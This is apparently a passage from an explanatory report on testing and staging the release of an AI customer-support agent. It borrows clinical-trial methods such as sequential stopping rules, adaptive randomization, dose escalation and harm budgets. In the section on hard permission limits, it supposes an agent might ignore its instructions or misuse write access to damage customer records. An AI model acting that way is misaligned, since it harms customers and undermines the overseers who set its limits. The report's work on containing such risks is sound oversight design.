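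The number of attempts also matters. In one example, an agent fails ten tests at each of four steps. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, developers can use these results to certify a risk below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can certify that risk over only ten attempts. A support agent that can retry a blocked refund is closer to the agent that keeps its progress, so its developers should count attempts as well as cases.

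Testing deliberately hard cases can also reduce the number needed. Suppose that all serious failures occur in disputes over account ownership, which make up 1% of cases. Testing 300 disputes without a serious failure would limit the failure rate to 1% among disputes, and therefore to one in 10,000 overall. The company would have to know the true share of disputes, and its test disputes would have to resemble real ones. It would also need separate evidence about the other 99% of cases, which the 300 disputes don't test. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in real use, but only where the developer knows how the proportions differ.

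### Cases that share a cause

Every formula so far treats cases as independent. If the company assigns whole customers to a policy and some customers send several cases, those cases tend to turn out alike, and each new one adds less information. With m cases per customer, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ, the *intracluster correlation*, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between customers rather than differences among one customer's cases. With five cases per customer and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the two-arm trial needs about 3,250 cases instead of 1,800. In a SMART, the company multiplies this factor by the one for the second randomization.

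NeCamp and colleagues applied both factors to ADEPT, a trial that randomized about 60 community clinics to different ways of introducing a mental health programme. They expected a ρ of 0.01, so with ten patients per clinic the clustering factor was only 1.09. Clinics that one of these approaches failed to help were randomized again, which added a factor of 1.4. The trial could then detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations with 80% power.

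Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. If one business sends the support company 200 cases and ρ is 0.05, those cases carry as much information as 18 independent ones. Sending more cases could never raise that number above 20. The company would learn more from a few cases from each of many customers. It could also randomize each case separately, so that both policies serve the same customers and differences between customers largely cancel out. But a customer's bad experience with one policy could then affect how the next case goes under the other.

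The problem is more serious with copies of an AI agent because they share every flaw, whereas different doctors have different habits and blind spots. The rule of three still holds if the flaw shows up independently from case to case, such as when a customer uses an unusual phrase. It doesn't hold if something triggers the flaw in all copies at once, such as a change to the refund software or the last day of the financial year. Within such an event ρ is close to 1, so a thousand cases provide about as much information as one.

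For failures of this kind, the number of clean weeks matters more than the number of clean cases. If such triggers occur independently from week to week, showing that they occur in fewer than one week in 100 takes 300 clean weeks, or almost six years. The company can't wait that long, but it can rehearse the triggers it knows about, such as software updates, before they occur. It can also spread its trial cases over three months instead of three days, to cover more of the conditions that could make every copy fail together without exposing more customers.

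## What may be checked or changed while the trial is running?

The support company may check its results while the trial runs, stop early, or send more cases to whichever policy is doing better, provided it sets the rules before it sees any outcomes. The figure of 1,800 cases for its two-arm trial assumes a single analysis at the end. If a team tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will declare a difference between two equally good policies about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% for five unrelated tests, and it is lower here only because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. With 20 checks, the rate rises to about 25%.

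### Stopping boundaries

A *group-sequential* design allows a planned number of checks and raises the bar at each one, so that the total false positive rate stays at 5%. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every check. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls almost to the ordinary 1.96 standard errors. With five checks, the observed difference has to exceed this many standard errors:

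| Share of planned cases finished | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 |

To keep 80% power, the company would have to plan for up to 2,210 cases with the Pocock boundary, but 1,850 with O'Brien-Fleming. If the new policy really is five points better, either trial would stop after about 1,450 cases on average. O'Brien-Fleming is usually the better choice for showing a benefit, because it adds so few cases when the trial runs to the end.

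Early stopping exaggerates the benefit. The Pocock boundary requires an observed gain of about nine points at the first check, so the estimate from a trial that stops there will be almost twice the true gain of five points. The company should treat such an estimate as too high when it predicts the policy's effect after release.

Both boundaries assume that the company knows in advance when it will check. *Error spending* relaxes this assumption. The company chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% it may use by each point in the trial, for example 5% times the share of cases finished. With this function, a first check at 40% could use 2%, so a p-value below 0.02 would stop the trial. A second check at 70% could use another 1.5%. The company can add or move checks, but it must not do so because the results look promising.

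### Checking after every case

Some methods stay valid however often the company checks and whenever it decides to stop. The *mixture sequential probability ratio test* compares how well the data fit a range of possible differences with how well they fit no difference at all. For large samples, with n cases under each policy, the ratio is:

Λₙ = √( V / (V + nτ²) ) × exp( n²τ²d² / (2V(V + nτ²)) )

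Here d is the observed difference and V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), or 0.2875 for the support company. The company chooses τ in advance based on the size of the difference it expects, say 0.05. It declares a difference as soon as Λₙ reaches 20. If the policies are equally good, Λₙ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, which gives the 5% limit.

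The same calculation produces a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals with a new one after each case. There is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true difference. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing it only at one sample size chosen in advance.

A sequential test that lets the company announce a benefit on any day has less power than a single analysis. After 900 cases per policy, the observed difference has to exceed 5.4 points, compared with 3.5 points in a trial with a single analysis. The chance of detecting a five-point gain within 1,800 cases falls from 80% to a little over 50%, and the company would need about 3,000 cases to get back to 80%. This loss of power is hard to justify for announcing a benefit, but easier to justify when watching for harm, because a scheduled check may come too late. Uber uses sequential tests to watch for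 harm during software releases.

### Different rules for harm, futility and benefit

The company can use a separate stopping rule for each of three situations, because a mistake has different consequences in each. The rule for benefit should be strict, because stopping for benefit leads to release, and a false positive would give every customer a policy that is no better than the old one and may be worse.

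A *futility* rule stops a trial that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that, halfway through, the new policy is two points behind. Even if it is truly five points better, the trial now has only about a 6% chance of ending with a significant gain. Stopping here can't produce a false claim of benefit, so the rule doesn't need to use any of the company's 5% allowance for such claims. The rule does reduce the trial's power somewhat, since a few of the trials it stops would have ended with a significant gain.

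A false alarm about harm usually does less damage than a missed one, because customers just go back to the policy they would have had without the trial. Suppose the company compares the policies after every 100 cases on each, and pauses if the new one is behind by more than 1.28 standard errors. If the new policy resolves 70% of cases and the old one 80%, the first check has a 64% chance of triggering a pause. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, that chance would be 38%. With the first O'Brien-Fleming threshold it would be about 0.2%, so a company that used that boundary for harm as well as benefit would have almost no early protection.

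Over five checks, the looser rule would pause roughly a quarter of trials in which the policies are equally good, but only about 2% of those in which the new one is five points better. After a pause, staff can read the failed cases and restart the trial if they find nothing wrong. The argument for a loose rule is weaker where the existing policy is dangerous, as in sepsis, because abandoning a better policy would lead to more deaths.

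Serious failures need a separate rule because they are too rare to compare by rate. A single refund sent to the wrong person should pause the trial until someone understands the cause. In medicine, an independent monitoring board usually reviews the interim results and applies such rules.

### When many cases are half finished

Partway through a SMART, there are cases at every stage. Suppose the support company has opened 600 cases, of which 480 have passed the second decision point and 300 have had their one-month check. The simplest interim analysis uses only those 300. A finished case that opened with B and went to a human normally counts as four cases, but here it counts as eight because only half of the opened cases have finished.

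*Interim Monitoring of Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials Using Partial Information* (Manschot, Laber and Davidian, 2022) introduced a way to use the other 300 as well. The analyst first uses the finished cases to fit a model that predicts the final outcome. This model then predicts outcomes for the cases that have passed the second decision but have no outcome yet. Using both the real and the predicted outcomes, the analyst fits a second model, which predicts the outcome from what was known at the first decision. The analyst then corrects the predictions with weighted real outcomes, as in the doubly robust estimators described earlier. Here the weights also account for the chance that a case has got this far.

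In their main simulation, Manschot and colleagues used a design with eight regimes, modelled on the breast cancer pain trial, and compared each regime with a fixed standard. Four of the regimes were truly better than the standard. Each version of the trial had one interim check, with a Pocock boundary, and was large enough for 80% power.

| Information used | Maximum patients | Average patients |
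|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of finished patients | 1,212 | 1,017 |
| The same, plus a model of outcomes | 872 | 760 |
| The same, plus unfinished patients | 869 | 729 |

Most of the reduction came from the outcome model, which would have helped just as much without an interim check. Including data from unfinished patients lowered the average by only another 31, or 4%. This further reduction was larger when more patients were between stages, but still small. The choice of stopping boundary mattered more. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the interim check stopped only about 1% of trials, because too few patients had finished for results to meet its strict threshold.

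The researchers also simulated the pain trial itself, with 284 planned patients. At the interim check on day 500, 35% of the planned patients had finished. One regime crossed even the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, so the trial could have stopped with 146 patients, 96 weeks early. When the analysis left out patients who had not finished, no regime crossed that boundary. This was a single simulated dataset, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it would help.

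The thresholds in that example were also higher than for a comparison of two policies, because any of eight regimes could cross them by luck. The Pocock threshold was 2.66 standard errors, compared with 1.88 for a single one-sided comparison with two checks. Two regimes crossed it, both starting with the full course of training. Stopping then would have shown that each beat the standard, but not which was better.

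The method assumes that every case takes the same time to move from one stage to the next. Support cases don't, and the ones that finish quickly are probably the easy ones, so an early check could make both policies look too good. The company can avoid most of this problem by measuring every outcome exactly one month after the case opened, so that the finished cases are the oldest ones. Manschot and colleagues also assumed that nobody drops out. They recommend choosing the trial's size as if the analysis would use weighting alone, so that the models can only improve on the plan.

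### Shifting cases towards the better regime

*Response-adaptive randomization* changes the odds of assignment as results come in. Norwood and colleagues adapted one popular version, *Thompson sampling*, to SMARTs. Each week, the software uses the results so far to generate a large number of plausible sets of values for the regimes, and counts how often each regime comes out best. If regime j is best in a share bⱼ of the sets, its probability of assignment for the next week is:

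probability of regime j = bⱼᶜ / Σₖ bₖᶜ

The constant c, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the assignment odds depend on the data so far. If the data give one of two regimes a 90% chance of being best, that regime receives 90% of new cases when c is 1, 75% when c is 0.5 and 50% when c is 0.

The software can assign a whole regime when a case opens, or draw again at each decision. Drawing again lets a case benefit from results that arrived after it opened, but is harder to run. Either way, the calculation has to use the final outcomes of whole regimes. If it used first-contact resolution instead, the software would assign more and more support cases to opening A, even though the best policy opens with B.

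In 1,000-patient simulations based on the pain trial, adaptive randomization put more patients on the best regime than equal randomization did, and average pain was lower. Stronger adaptation helped patients more, but it left so few on the worst regime that the estimates for that regime became unreliable. When the software made a new draw at each decision, mild adaptation identified the best regime more often than equal randomization did, but strong adaptation lost some of that advantage.

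The estimates tend to be too low because an option that does badly early gets fewer further cases, so early bad luck is averaged out less than early good luck. In an extreme example, an option works half the time, and the trial gives it nine more cases if its first one succeeds but drops it otherwise. Its observed success rate is zero half the time and averages 55% the other half, so the overall average is 27.5%, far below the true 50%. Real algorithms adapt much more gently, but the bias is in the same direction. Norwood and colleagues reweighted the data by period to make ordinary confidence intervals valid again, which largely worked except for the regimes with the fewest patients.

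### I-SPY2.2

I-SPY2.2 is a breast cancer trial that combines adaptive randomization with a second stage. Patients with one subtype of tumour first receive one of several experimental drugs. After about 12 weeks, doctors use scans and a biopsy to predict whether the cancer has gone. If it probably has, the patient can go straight to surgery. Otherwise the trial randomizes her again among the best established drugs for her subtype, and she can have a standard chemotherapy if that fails too. The outcome is a *pathological complete response*, meaning that surgeons find no remaining invasive cancer.

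*Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm. It starts with a period of equal randomization, so that a few unusual early results don't sway later assignments. It then updates the randomization odds at both stages based on which complete regime appears best. The trial was still running at the time, so the paper's evidence that the method works comes from simulations.

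The simulations covered 200 patients and six regimes under four sets of assumptions. The strongest adaptation raised the share of patients with a complete response by 2 to 3.5 percentage points, or four to seven patients in 200. The share whose treatment matched the best regime rose from about 25% to between 35% and 40%. In one scenario, the initial drug that cleared more tumours on its own (40% compared with 30%) belonged to the worse regimes. The algorithm briefly favoured that drug, then reversed once results from the later stages arrived.

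In that scenario, the best regime would have produced a response in 71% of patients. Equal randomization achieved 59% and the strongest adaptation 62%, so adaptation captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. Outcomes can take 38 weeks to arrive, and by then many patients have already started treatment. Adaptation also made the trial better at identifying the best regime in all four scenarios. The estimates of that regime's value were somewhat too low, and they became less precise mostly under the stronger versions of adaptation.

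### The dispute over adaptive randomization

Supporters argue that a trial shouldn't keep assigning half its patients to a treatment that is clearly doing worse. Wang, Deliu and colleagues (2023), in *SMART-EXAM*, add that researchers often have earlier data about who benefits from which treatment, so even odds are hard to defend, and that patients who expect a treatment they don't want may drop out or refuse to join. Their design keeps the first randomization even, then adjusts each non-responder's odds at the second stage according to the patient's preference and predicted benefit.

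Opponents of response-adaptive randomization worry about time trends, low power and biased estimates. In 2020, Proschan and Evans published *Resist the temptation of response-adaptive randomization*. Villar, Robertson and Rosenberger replied with *The temptation of overgeneralizing response-adaptive randomization*.

Changing the share of cases each policy receives during a trial can bias the comparison if success rates also change over time, but this problem has a solution. Suppose the old and new support policies are equally good, and each resolves 80% of cases in the first month and 90% in the second, when tickets happen to be easier. The company splits 1,000 cases evenly in the first month. The new policy takes a slight lead by chance, so in the second month the company assigns it 900 cases and the old one 100. Over both months, the new policy resolves about 1,210 of 1,400 cases (86%)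 and the old one about 490 of 600 (82%), because a larger share of the new policy's cases came in the easier month.

Inverse probability weighting removes this bias. For the old policy, the 400 successes among customers who had a one-in-two chance of being assigned to it count twice each, and the 90 among customers who had a one-in-ten chance count ten times each. That gives 1,700 successes in 2,000, or 85%. The new policy's weighted rate is also exactly 85%. But the old policy's estimate now depends heavily on the few customers who were assigned to it at one-in-ten chances.

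That loss of power is harder to accept in a two-arm trial. If the company's 1,800 cases end up split 75% to 25%, the chance of detecting a five-point gain falls from 80% to about 65%. In return, 450 more customers get the better policy and about 22 more cases are resolved. Once released, the better policy would resolve 500 more cases a month, so delaying the decision by even two days would cancel the benefit.

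Adaptation makes more sense when the trial has many options, because it can move cases away from the worst ones. It also makes more sense when the people in the trial are a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment. But it depends on outcomes arriving quickly. If the support company put all its cases into the trial, it would reach 1,800 in less than a week, more than three weeks before the first one-month outcomes arrived, so neither adaptation nor an interim check could change anything. To use either, the company would have to spread enrolment over several months, or use a faster outcome and accept that it measures something less important.

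*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Noy Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the trial begins with ordinary fixed randomization, and only data from this first part are used in the formal test of whether the treatment works. In the second part, an algorithm chooses which patients to enrol and what to give them, to learn who benefits most. The algorithm therefore cannot affect the main result, but the test has less power because it excludes the later patients. The second part also serves future patients more than current ones, since the algorithm selects cases where its estimates are uncertain.

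### Keeping every option alive

Adaptive trials normally set a minimum assignment probability for each option, because an option that stops receiving cases violates positivity. Both simulation studies of Thompson sampling kept these probabilities between 5% and 95%. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues, 2026) also requires them to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. It proves that weighted estimates then follow the usual bell curve in large samples if the probabilities settle over time, or if the averages of their inverses do. Thompson sampling may not settle when two options are equally good, because chance results can keep shifting the probabilities between them.

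A minimum assignment probability at each decision is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the weights multiply across decisions. With a 5% minimum at two decisions, one case can count as 20 × 20 = 400 cases. Assigning whole regimes at the start avoids this multiplication, but the minimums then commit many cases to inferior regimes. In simulations by Norwood and colleagues with eight regimes, the software applied the probability limits and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, so even a clearly superior regime could receive at most 73% of new patients.

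When the company's harm rule stops an option, the company should drop that option's probability to zero, even though this is below the floor. It then has to judge policies that use the option only on data from before the stop. Because the probabilities change from week to week, the company has to log those in force at each assignment, not just the final ones.

### What regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biological products in 2019, and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) released a draft guideline, E20, in June 2025. Both define an adaptive design as one in which researchers plan any changes in advance, rather than after seeing the results. Under both, researchers should also control the chance of a false conclusion, produce reliable estimates of the benefit and restrict access to interim results.

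The FDA permits response-adaptive randomization if the analysis accounts for it, and notes that it works best when outcomes arrive quickly. A learned policy for insulin dosing would probably count as a medical device, which the FDA covers in separate 2016 guidance on adaptive designs. None of these documents applies to a support company, but their restriction on who sees interim results is worth copying. If a live dashboard showed the whole team that the new policy was doing worse, staff might step in on its cases, and the trial would no longer test the policy alone.

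## How fast can exposure to the new policy be raised?

The support company can raise exposure as fast as results come in, provided the losses it risks stay within a limit set in advance. With a limit of 20 lost successes, a method described below allows the new policy 94 cases in the first week and, if the policy keeps doing well, about 300 in the second and half of all cases in the third. But this method controls only the number of cases, which is one part of exposure.

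### What the company can raise

| Part of exposure | Cautious setting | Later setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 1% | 50% |
| Kinds of case | Password resets | Billing disputes |
| Permitted actions | Answering questions | Issuing refunds |
| Reversibility | Refunds that staff can cancel for 24 hours | Refunds that go out at once |
| Human review | Before every action | A sample afterwards |

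The share of cases determines how many customers a fault can reach. The other settings affect how often the policy makes a harmful mistake and how much damage each mistake does.

A *gate* is a condition, fixed in advance, that the policy must meet before the company raises exposure to it. It can be a number of cases without a serious failure, such as Utah's 250 prescription renewals, or a lower bound on the success rate.

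Suppose the company moves from 1% of cases to 10%, adds billing disputes and stops reviewing refunds, all in one week, and wrong refunds become more common. The policy may be bad at disputes, or it may always have made these errors and staff used to catch them. The company can't tell which, so it has to reverse all three changes. The logs may not reveal the cause either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent's wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step that caused a failure.

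Cancer researchers have the same problem when they combine two drugs. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) planned to keep the dose of pazopanib fixed and raise only the dose of radioactive iodine. Side effects and slow recruitment ended the trial before they raised it. Patients took pazopanib alone for four weeks before receiving the iodine. One patient needed a lower dose in that period because of fatigue, and later had a serious reaction on the combination. If the patient had started both drugs together, the doctors would not have known that pazopanib alone was causing fatigue.

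*Design of a Phase I Drug Combination Study with Adaptive Allocation* (Wages, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that can raise the dose of either of two drugs, but only one drug at a time and by one level. Doctors judge which drug caused a side effect by its type, attributing mouth inflammation to one drug and a shortage of certain white blood cells, on its own, to the other. Some reactions fit neither pattern, or fit both. The support company could likewise trace a wrong refund to the permission to issue refunds, but a confusing reply could have almost any cause.

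Raising one thing at a time has drawbacks. *Escalation strategies for combination therapy Phase I trials* (Sweeting and Mander, 2012) found in simulations that trials that never raised the doses of both drugs together were inefficient and identified fewer tolerable combinations.

### How doctors raise the dose of a new drug

Most first trials of cancer drugs look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors usually follow the *3+3 rule*, in which they give a dose to three patients and count how many have a serious side effect of a kind defined in advance. If none does, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have one, the trial stops and the doctors choose the next lower dose.

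When a dose seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance that the doctors go higher is:

chance of raising the dose = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

If a dose harms 30% of patients, the chance that doctors using the rule will increase it is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or 49%, so they are about as likely to go higher as to stop. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed, and the second is the chance that exactly one is, followed by three who are not. Even if the dose harms 40% of patients, doctors would increase it 31% of the time.

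Three or six patients are too few to measure a rate of harm. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, calculated that when none of three patients at the chosen dose has been harmed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 71%. The rule can also be too cautious. In one of their examples, four doses harm 5%, 10%, 33% and 60% of patients, and doctors following the rule would choose the 10% dose half the time, even if they were prepared to accept a rate of about 33%.

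The *continual reassessment method* uses the results from every dose to estimate the risk at each one. Before the trial, researchers choose a target rate of harm, often between 20% and 35%, and guess the rate at each dose. In one common version, each estimate is the initial guess raised to a power c, which researchers estimate from the results. If more patients are harmed than expected, c falls below 1 and all the estimates rise. At c = 0.8, for example, a guess of 5% becomes 9% and a guess of 33% becomes 41%. The next patients get the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

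*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial that tested five doses to find the one at which 33% of patients would have serious side effects. After three patients took the lowest dose without serious harm, the model's recommended next dose was the highest, but the doctors chose the middle one. The trial eventually treated 12 of its 18 patients at the fourth dose, and four of them had serious side effects, exactly the target rate. Under the 3+3 rule, at most six patients could have received that dose. Wheeler and colleagues recommend that trials never skip an untested dose when increasing the dose. The same restriction is sensible for software that decides how quickly to release a policy.

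The continual reassessment method's advantage over the 3+3 rule depends on having enough doses and reasonable initial guesses. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley simulated trials with only three doses and found no benefit over 3+3. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that about 74% of the cancer trials it reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used the 3+3 rule, compared with 88% in an earlier review.

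### Where the comparison with a dose fails

When the policy's share of cases rises from 1% to 20%, a fault would reach more customers, but each customer whose case it handles faces much the same risk, unless the extra cases overload something. Results from the first stage therefore apply directly to the second. This differs from raising the dose of a drug, which increases the danger to each person who takes it.

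New permissions and harder kinds of case raise the risk in each case, but combinations of the two have no natural order of risk. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* points out that trials of a single drug can assume that harm rises with each dose. Combinations of drugs have no such order. Similarly, nobody knows in advance whether handling billing disputes without the power to issue refunds is riskier than handling simple cases with it.

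Dose-finding trials also have a different aim. They look for a dose with a chosen rate of harm, because doctors have usually assumed that higher doses of a cancer drug work better. The support company has no reason to look for a policy that fails as often as customers will tolerate. Cancer researchers are also moving away from the assumption about higher doses. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 722 papers on dose-finding methods in light of an FDA initiative that began in 2021. The FDA now wants researchers to consider late side effects and to compare several doses, preferably in randomized trials.

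The company should spread the AI agent's first cases over several days so that staff can see how the early ones go. Otherwise, the agent could open a hundred cases in the same minute and make the same mistake in all of them. Drug trials take a similar precaution. After disasters in two early trials, researchers who treat several patients at the same dose must have measures in place to monitor them, and regulators may require safety results from the first patient before the others in the group start.

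### Uber's three schedules

Software companies usually raise the share of users who get the new version and keep everything else fixed. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber releases a change to its app. In the paper's example, the new version reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, spending one day at each stage. Each rollout covers a single feature so that engineers can trace a problem to it. Several rollouts can run at once because each randomizes users separately.

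A sequential test of the kind described in the previous section watches for harm throughout. A lack of alarms may only mean that too few users have seen the feature, so a separate rule decides how quickly to expand. Uber compared three:

- *Time-based.* The feature moves to the next stage after a fixed time without an alarm.
- *Power-based.* The next stage is just large enough to have, say, an 80% chance of detecting a stated loss. If the loss observed so far is larger than that, fewer users are enough to confirm it, so the stage is smaller.
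- *Risk-based.* The next stage is as large as possible while the estimated chance of exceeding a total loss, such as 1,000 users who fail to book a trip, stays below a limit.

The researchers took a week of data from a harmless feature and randomly split the users 200 times to simulate harmless releases. They then added an artificial harm averaging 5% to simulate bad ones. They tried the time-based schedule at two speeds, with a second stage of 5% or 10%.

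| Schedule | Hours to detect a harmful feature | Hours to release a harmless one | Harmful releases that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was fastest in both directions. It was also the only one designed to keep the chance of exceeding the loss limit to 10%. It exceeded the limit in 12% of its 200 runs, and the difference could be due to chance. But the slow time-based schedule exceeded the limit no more often, and the average loss was similar under all four schedules, between 124 and 141 units. Zhao and colleagues warn that different settings could change the ranking. They recommend starting with a time-based schedule because it is simple and engineers can see what it will do.

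### A budget for harm

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) develops the risk-based idea further. The company chooses a harm budget B, the largest total loss it will accept over the whole release, and δ, the highest probability of exceeding B that it will tolerate. The loss is the number of successes the old policy would have achieved in the new policy's cases, minus the number the new policy achieved. Nobody can observe the first number, so the method estimates it from the cases the old policy handled.

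The company then divides δ among the stages. If stage t has a probability Δₜ of using up the budget, the tolerances must satisfy:

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5% and five stages with equal shares, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.02%. The company can also choose unequal shares or set them as the trial proceeds.

Suppose the new policy has already handled M cases with S successes. The next stage may give it the largest number of cases m for which:

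S + mμ₁ − (M + m)μ₀ − z√V ≥ −B

V = m²s₁² + mσ₁² + (M + m)²s₀² + (M + m)σ₀²

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the current estimates of the new and old policies' success rates, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations expressing the uncertainty in those estimates, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of single-case outcomes. The stage's tolerance determines z, which is 2.32 for a tolerance of 1.02%. The terms before z√V give the expected gain or loss over all the new policy's cases, including those in the next stage. Subtracting z√V allows for bad luck and errors in the estimates. Squaring turns the condition into a quadratic equation in m, which software can solve without simulating thousands of possible releases. The method never assigns the new policy more than half of a stage's cases.

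For the support company, let the budget be 20 lost successes and the standard deviation of each outcome 0.4, which is right for a success rate of 80%. Before the first stage the company expects no difference between the policies, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each policy's success rate. M and S are zero and the two estimates cancel out, which leaves:

2.32 × √(0.005m² + 0.32m) ≤ 20

The largest whole number that satisfies this is 94.

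The first-stage size of 94 cases depends heavily on how sure the company was beforehand. If it had used a standard deviation of 0.1 for each success rate, the first stage would have been 53 cases, and with 0.2 it would have been 28. A company that expected the new policy to be ten points worse could start with 59. The 5% guarantee is also an average over the policies the company thought possible. If the new policy resolves only 50% of cases, a first stage of 94 has roughly a 90% chance of exceeding the budget. The first stage should therefore be based on a pessimistic guess, and Uber's researchers used one in their comparison.

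The data matter more after the first stage. Suppose each stage lasts one week and includes 2,500 cases, and the old policy resolves 80% of the cases it keeps.

| New policy's successes in its first 94 cases | Cases allowed in the second week |
|---|---|
| 80 (85%) | 302 |
| 75 (80%) | 121 |
| 66 (70%) | 10 |

A bad first week nearly stops the release. If the new policy instead resolves 85% of cases in each of the first two weeks, the budget no longer restricts the third week, and the policy can handle half of the cases, or 1,250.

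Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of data. With a tolerance of 5%, only about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget, including when outcomes were yes or no or when extreme values were common. When they simulated a feature that started out harmful but improved between stages, as software does when engineers fix faults, holding back some of the budget for later stages made the overall release faster. In a reconstruction of a six-stage release at LinkedIn, a version of the method that held back budget produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement.

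The method failed to protect the budget when the new feature got steadily worse, because it sized each stage using earlier, better results. The support company could cause the same failure by adding harder cases as it raises the share. When it adds billing disputes, it should give them their own small first stage and their own budget rather than rely on the policy's record with password resets.

### What the budget takes for granted

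The company can't set the size of a stage until it knows the previous stage's outcomes. If it counts a success only after its one-month check, the first 94 cases count as unresolved for a month. During that month, their possible losses take up the whole budget, so the company can't assign the new policy any more cases. Five stages would then take about six months instead of five weeks. The company could use a faster measure, such as whether the customer confirms the fix, but it would then miss fixes that fail later.

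Under this budget, gains also offset losses. If 30 customers lose a solution that the old policy would have found and 25 others gain one, the method counts five lost successes. Early gains can offset later losses too, which is partly why the third week above has so much room. A company that doesn't want to offset harm to some customers with gains to others should set a separate limit on the number of customers harmed. The company would have to count failures that staff can recognise, because nobody can see which customers would have done better under the old policy.

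Finally, the calculation treats cases as independent once the policies' success rates are known. If the new policy's outcomes within a stage have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because a fault in the refund software affects many of them, the first stage should be 64 cases instead of 94. The calculation also assumes that one case doesn't affect another. If the new policy overloads the human support desk, the calculation doesn't count the resulting harm to customers under the old policy towards the budget.

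### Why permissions need hard limits

The average loss reveals little about rare disasters. Suppose the new policy permanently deletes a customer's account in one case in 1,000, but otherwise has a success rate five percentage points higher than the old one. The deletions lower its success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it could expand to half of all cases within the budget. Handling 5,000 cases a month, it would delete about five accounts monthly. The first 94 cases would have only a 9% chance of including a deletion, and even if they included none, the deletion rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

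The company could count a deletion as, say, 50 lost successes. Li and colleagues describe a version of their method that allows other measures of harm, though they left its full evaluation to later work. But estimates based on past cases can't reflect a harm that hasn't occurred yet. At that weight, a single deletion would exceed the budget of 20, and the 9% chance of one in the first stage is far above the 1.02% allowed.

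Giving the agent only a small share of cases doesn't limit what it can do in any one of them. An agent with write access to the customer database could damage every customer's records while handling a single password reset.

The company therefore needs limits that hold whatever the policy does. If the refund software blocks any refund above $100 and allows the agent at most 20 refunds a day, the agent can't pay out more than $2,000 a day. This maximum doesn't depend on the agent's success rate, a prior guess or whether cases are independent. The limits should be in the software and not just in the agent's instructions, which it might not follow. Limiting the daily total matters as much as limiting each refund, since an agent could otherwise make many small mistakes quickly.

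Huo and colleagues advise organizations to decide in advance which of an agent's decisions need a person's approval, which a person can review afterwards and which need no review. They also recommend a procedure for rolling back a failed release. Switching off the agent stops further damage, but it doesn't recall a payment or an email that has already gone out. An organization should keep requiring approval for actions that nobody can undo, even after hundreds of cases without an error. It can often make an action reversible instead, for example by marking an account for deletion and waiting 30 days.

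These limits change what the trial measures. A policy that can't issue large refunds may hand more cases to staff, and its success rate under that limit doesn't show how well it would do without the limit. When the company lifts a limit, it should treat the change as a new step with its own gate.

### A comparison at every stage

If the company keeps assigning cases at random as it expands, every stage adds data to the comparison between the policies. After two good weeks of the schedule above, the new policy would have handled 396 cases and the old one about 4,600. If the company analyzed the results only once, at that point, it would have about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

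The support company has to compare the policies within each week, because the new policy's share changes and an easier or harder week could otherwise bias the result, as with adaptive randomization. Uber avoids this bias by giving the old and new versions equal numbers of users at each stage before the last and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. The support company can keep all its data if it calculates the difference between the policies for each week and then averages those differences.

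Randomization can also separate the effects of two changes made in the same week. Suppose the new policy gets 500 cases, and the company wants both to allow refunds and to stop reviewing messages before they go out. It can toss one coin for each change in every case, which creates four groups of about 125:

| | Messages reviewed | Messages not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
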